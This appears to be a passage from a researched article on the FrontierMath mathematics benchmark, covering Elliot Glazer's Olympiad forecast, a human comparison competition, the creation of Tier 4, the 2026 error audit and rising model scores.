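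The Tier 4 rows are more informative because Romer's objection does not apply to them. OpenAI could not hire anyone to solve problems it had never seen, and both models did better on those problems than on the ones OpenAI had. This is decent evidence against large-scale cheating by 2025 and 2026. It makes Glazer's guess about o3 somewhat more plausible but can't confirm a score from a different model a year earlier.

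### The Olympiad forecast

Matolcsi asked Glazer about the o3 result the day after OpenAI announced it. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Matolcsi recalls that Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal. This was a reasonable inference, since Glazer had pointed out on X that only some FrontierMath problems were at the frontier and the easier ones were closer to Olympiad level, so a model that could solve a quarter of the whole benchmark ought to manage a contest for school students.

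By March 2025 Matolcsi thought both of them had read too much into the score. The public could not yet use o3, but it could use o3-mini, which solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python in OpenAI's own tests. That was at least as good as o3's 25%. Yet as far as Matolcsi knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, so o3's score was no reason to expect a gold medal.

He also found it odd that, by OpenAI's figures, the model had solved more than 28% of Tier 3, the hardest tier, which was barely below its overall score. In Epoch AI's tests, o3-mini at a lower reasoning setting had a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers. Matolcsi suspected that a similar share of problems in each tier had turned out to need few ideas.

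Glazer replied in the comments by mid-March. Epoch AI had measured 11% for o3-mini at its high setting, about a third of OpenAI's 32%. Nobody at Epoch AI knew exactly how OpenAI had got the higher number. Glazer suggested some combination of "extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote". Majority vote means taking a model's most common answer over many attempts. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get such performance out of o3-mini, "and certainly not performance capable of 'crushing IMO problems'". In other words, Matolcsi had tested a much weaker system than the one behind OpenAI's score.

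The changed problem set matters even less here than it did for o3. About 58 correct answers out of 180 would be 20% of the later set even if the model solved none of the new problems, still well above 11%.

Glazer had some inside knowledge of the better run because he had its reasoning traces, the text that the model wrote while working towards each answer. They were extremely long and read like a kind of dialogue, in which the model did "a pretty good job of catching its own errors/hallucinations", went back, and tried other paths until it was confident in one. On the Olympiad question, Matolcsi had seen o3-mini go in circles and doubted that more time would help, but the traces suggested that it did. They could not show whether the model was able to write a full proof, since FrontierMath problems never require one. Glazer was still analysing the traces and said that he would revise his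 IMO predictions based on what he learned.

The forecast was soon overtaken when systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal threshold at the July 2025 Olympiad. They were the first AI systems to do so, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered and tested its model on the problems separately. Each system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

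Neither company used a model that the public could buy. Tomorrow's World Today reports that researchers also gave the problems to publicly available models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and an OpenAI model from the o4 series, and that none scored more than 13 points. The released o3 therefore probably could not have won the kind of medal Glazer had in mind. Although he was wrong about the model, AI systems did win gold within seven months of his forecast, close to when he expected.

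A year later, "crush" was a fair description. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. Xiaohongshu said its model had worked without human help and that the IMO's organisers had graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

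### Doubts about secrecy

The exchange with Matolcsi also led Glazer to question Epoch AI's decision to keep FrontierMath's problems private. Outsiders could not examine the problems that o3-mini had solved and judge its higher score for themselves, and Glazer agreed that privacy made such improvements "less legible to the public". Epoch AI planned to compensate by publishing the problem authors' comments on the reasoning traces and holding a competition for humans, but Glazer was not sure that keeping the problems private justified such "roundabout efforts".

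For later benchmarks he suggested "IMO-style releases", in which Epoch AI would collect about 30 new problems in a month, test all the models on them immediately, and then publish them. Epoch would not have to keep the problems secret for years, and mathematicians could read them while the results were still recent. A mistake like the one in Järviniemi's public sample would probably be found sooner, although the models would already have been scored.

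At thirty problems a month, the scheme would have needed 360 a year, more than FrontierMath's entire original commission. The monthly scores would also have been noisy, so a model that solves 30% of such problems in the long run could easily score 15% one month and 45% the next. And if one month's problems were easier than the last month's, scores could rise without any improvement in the models.

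Matolcsi liked the idea but doubted that anyone could keep producing good problems with numerical answers at that rate. He preferred existing competitions that ask for proofs, where the students' results would provide a human comparison.

Glazer could not simply have applied the idea to FrontierMath, because OpenAI owned the problems and Epoch AI needed its written permission to share them. Järviniemi had wanted to take the more modest step of publishing problems once all the leading models could solve them, but assumed that the deal with OpenAI ruled this out too.

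## Tier 4, comparisons with mathematicians and Glazer's later position, 2025 to 2026

### The human competition

The competition for humans that Glazer had mentioned to Matolcsi took place in spring 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* scheduled it for 30 March in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and offered each participant $150, with larger prizes for the best.

About 40 people competed at MIT. Roughly half were exceptional undergraduates and the rest had more specialised training, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven problems were "general" ones suited to a good undergraduate, and the other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry,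 combinatorics and number theory. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and a bonus point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem.

Epoch AI gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved five of them, or 22%. The average team solved 19%, a difference of less than one problem, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. The eight teams combined solved 35%, including every problem o4-mini solved.

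The human average understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. The combined figure probably overstates it, because it includes up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had only one. Epoch AI put the fair human figure for these 23 problems at 20–30%.

Epoch AI then tried to estimate how the teams would have done on the whole benchmark, where Tier 3 made up 40% of the problems, compared with 70% in the competition. Weighting the results by tier gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams combined. But the same method gave o4-mini about 37%, although it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition had only three Tier 2 problems, which determined 40% of the adjusted score, so one more correct answer among them would have raised it by 13 points. Epoch AI put the human baseline at 30–50% and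 acknowledged that it was unsure the adjustment was sound.

Epoch AI had chosen problems that needed little background or matched the participants' training, to offset the model's wider knowledge. But the time limit hurt the humans, because a team of five had only about one person-hour per problem, and many FrontierMath problems are meant to take a specialist several hours. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

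The June 2026 revision raised a more serious doubt, because if the competition's 23 problems were typical of Tiers 1 to 3, about ten were faulty and a team could have lost points for correct work.

The competition measured how many problems o4-mini could solve, but not how it solved them. Epoch AI asked in its report whether the models were simply guessing and promised to return to the question. Glazer's study of the o3-mini traces addressed the same question, since a model's text can show whether it derived an answer or extrapolated from a few cases. His role in the competition is less clear, since Epoch AI does not name him in its report or say who chose the problems.

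### Problems for the fourth tier

According to Scientific American, once o4-mini could solve about a fifth of the existing problems, Glazer turned to a fourth tier meant to challenge even academic mathematicians. Epoch AI wanted it to measure progress "towards autonomous research capability". The finished tier had 50 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of them as "short-term research projects" by professors and postdocs.

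Epoch AI asked each mathematician who came to the final meeting to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. A computer still had to be able to check the answer. Yang-Hui He, who worked on the tier, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Epoch AI's own rules are looser and do not require the answer to be a number.

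One of the two public samples, by the number theorist Ken Ono, gives an idea of the level. It begins with two functions of a complex number $q$ inside the unit circle:

$$F = 1+\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{q^{n^2}}{(1+q)^2(1+q^2)^2\cdots(1+q^n)^2}, \qquad G=\prod_{n\ge 1}\frac{(1-q^n)(1-q^{2n-1})}{1+q^n}.$$

$F$ is one of Ramanujan's mock theta functions, series with almost the same symmetries as functions called modular forms. $G$ is essentially a modular form. The solution has three steps.

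1. Find two primes, which the problem defines through several conditions from algebraic number theory, including one on an elliptic curve. They turn out to be 227 and 5.
2. Let $q$ approach a certain 20th root of unity, $\zeta$ (a complex number whose 20th power is 1), and find the limit $\alpha$ of $F-G+F/G-G/F$. Both functions grow without bound, but their difference does not. The two ratios both tend to 1, so they cancel. A theorem that Ono proved with Amanda Folsom and Robert Rhoades turns what remains into a finite sum:

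$$\alpha=-4\sum_{n=0}^{9}\zeta^{n+1}(1+\zeta)^2(1+\zeta^2)^2\cdots(1+\zeta^n)^2.$$

3. Find the minimal polynomial $P$ of $\alpha$, meaning the polynomial of lowest degree with rational coefficients and leading coefficient 1 that has $\alpha$ as a root. Let $d$ be the degree of the number field that its roots generate. The answer is $(P(227)+P(5))^4/d$, an integer of some 70 digits.

Yang-Hui He rightly says that mathematicians outside the specialism cannot even parse the question, but most of the difficulty is in knowing the theorem. A solver who knows it can finish with a short program, while one who doesn't must either rediscover it or subtract two enormous, nearly equal numbers with great precision. On Glazer's three ratings, the problem requires a lot of background and much less creativity or execution. This suits an AI system that knows the literature, though a single sample may not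 be typical of the tier.

Epoch AI paid $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Using one model as the filter makes that model look worse than its rivals on the finished test. A model also fails a problem when the stored answer is wrong, so a problem with a mistake that the reviewers missed could earn its author the same payment as a very good one.

The participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because the organisers feared that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. OpenAI again paid for the work and had access to the problems, apart from a held-out set. This time Epoch AI disclosed both facts on the public page for the final meeting before it took place, as it had promised after the dispute in January.

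### The Berkeley meeting

Suitable problems were arriving slowly, so Glazer wanted the mathematicians in one room. Epoch AI brought 30 of them to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025, where they split into groups of six and tried to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. A panel of judges including Ono assessed problems from the meeting and from earlier in the project. The prize for the best problem was based on its originality, its depth and how long the judges expected it to resist AI.

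By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model failed to solve. Even if all ten went into Tier 4, they made up only a fifth of it, so most of the tier's problems probably came from outside the meeting.

In the best-known story from the weekend, reported by Scientific American, Ono gave o4-mini a problem that experts would recognise as "an open question in number theory". The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version for practice, and produced a correct solution about ten minutes after it started. Its answer included the line "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!" Ono warned the other participants on Signal early the next morning, and later called this kind of reasoning "frightening".

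The "open question" was probably one without a published answer rather than one that nobody could answer. Participants were supposed to write problems they could solve themselves, Ono could tell quickly that the answer was right, and he called the question "a good Ph.D.-level problem". He was also a paid consultant to Epoch AI, though this gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a model that was solving the group's problems.

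The magazine's description of the meeting as "clandestine" is misleading, because Epoch AI had a public web page for it that gave Glazer's name and email address for mathematical questions. The secrecy rules protected the problems. The article's claim that older models' scores of under 2% prove they "lacked the ability to reason" also goes too far, because a first-year mathematics student would score close to zero on FrontierMath too.

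Yang-Hui He's later account confirms the size and purpose of the meeting, but its chronology is unreliable in places. For example, it dates FrontierMath's launch to December 2024, a month too late. At the time, Yang-Hui He told the magazine that o4-mini was doing what "a very, very good graduate student" would do, and more. But He and Ono both worried that people would trust its answers too readily. He joked that the model had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it presented everything so confidently.

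### Rising scores and the 2026 audit

GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's standard test in autumn 2025. A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Original | 13%, as first graded |
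| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Original | 31% |
| AI co-mathematician (Google) | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Corrected | 88% |

Google's AI co-mathematician is an agentic system rather than a single model. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and *AI co-mathematician* reports that the developers never saw the problems or watched the system work. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that others had. Its score isn't directly comparable with those of single models because the staff used the system's own interface instead of Epoch AI's standard test software.

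In January 2026, Epoch AI found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch AI regraded old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other was worded incorrectly, so Epoch AI had to run the leading models again.

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and the number found to have errors rose. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, having fixed or removed 147 of the 350 problems.

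| | Original size | Corrected | Removed | New size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The share of faulty problems was 43% in the first three tiers and 38% in Tier 4. The $7,500 payments therefore do not seem to have made Tier 4 worse than the rest, although 50 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Both figures are far above Epoch AI's original estimate of 1 in 20. One likely reason is that reviewers who read an author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake. A solver who starts from scratch is more likely to notice it, but few people had the time or expertise to solve hundreds of these problems. Repeated disagreement between the models and a stored answer became a useful sign that the answer was wrong only once the models could solve most of the sound problems.

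Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the rankings stayed much the same, as one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered all the strong models' scores. On the original Tier 4, a system that solved every sound problem but matched none of the faulty answers would have scored only 60–65%. The AI co-mathematician's 48% was about three-quarters of that maximum.

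The correction therefore explains part of the jump from 48% to 88%, but the models had also improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026. Faulty problems alone could not plausibly account for a rise from there to 88%.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, almost the same as on Tier 4, so the fourth tier was no longer noticeably harder for the best model. By September, according to Yang-Hui He, OpenAI's latest models had reached slightly more than 90% on Tier 4, with Anthropic's close behind. These scores cannot usefully be compared with the results of the human competition, because its participants worked on the uncorrected problems, none of which came from Tier 4.

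### From known answers to open problems

He concludes from the Tier 4 scores that AI can solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. This goes too far, because every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew and that a computer can check, so somebody had already found a method that works. A mathematician choosing a research problem usually doesn't know whether any method will work.

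Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems is a better guide. Participants in Berkeley had already discussed a possible "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians could not answer. According to He, about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities in May 2026 to propose such problems, and Epoch AI accepted about 50. The proposers and referees graded these in advance by importance.

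| Grade | Problems | Solved by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI systems solved five of the ten without human help, and people working with AI solved the other five. A success rate of about 20% is much lower than 90%, but remarkable for problems nobody had been able to solve.

Epoch AI also found a way to ask for proofs without paying people to read them. According to its *AI in math*, FrontierMath Erdős, announced on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 significant problems of Paul Erdős that were open that August. Each is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and an AI system must prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. This largely answers Matolcsi's complaint that FrontierMath tested numerical answers instead of proofs. Because the problems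 were unsolved, Epoch AI also had no solutions to keep secret.

### Glazer's position since Tier 4

Glazer was still Epoch AI's contact for mathematical questions in spring 2025, when it was preparing the Berkeley meeting. A March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's staff page does not list him. It lists Falkman Olsson, who wrote the launch announcement with him, and Greg Burnham, a senior researcher who later helped announce FrontierMath Erdős. Glazer also has no byline on the mathematics publications Epoch AI lists from October 2025 to September 2026, although the team signed one of these publications collectively.

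Glazer had therefore probably left the staff by March 2026, although a staff page can omit contractors and bylines do not list everyone who worked on a project. Neither a departure date nor a new post has been confirmed. There is also no evidence that he took part in the 2026 audit, which Epoch AI announced two months after the date of that staff page. In its notices about the audit, Epoch AI does not identify who introduced the errors or who found them.
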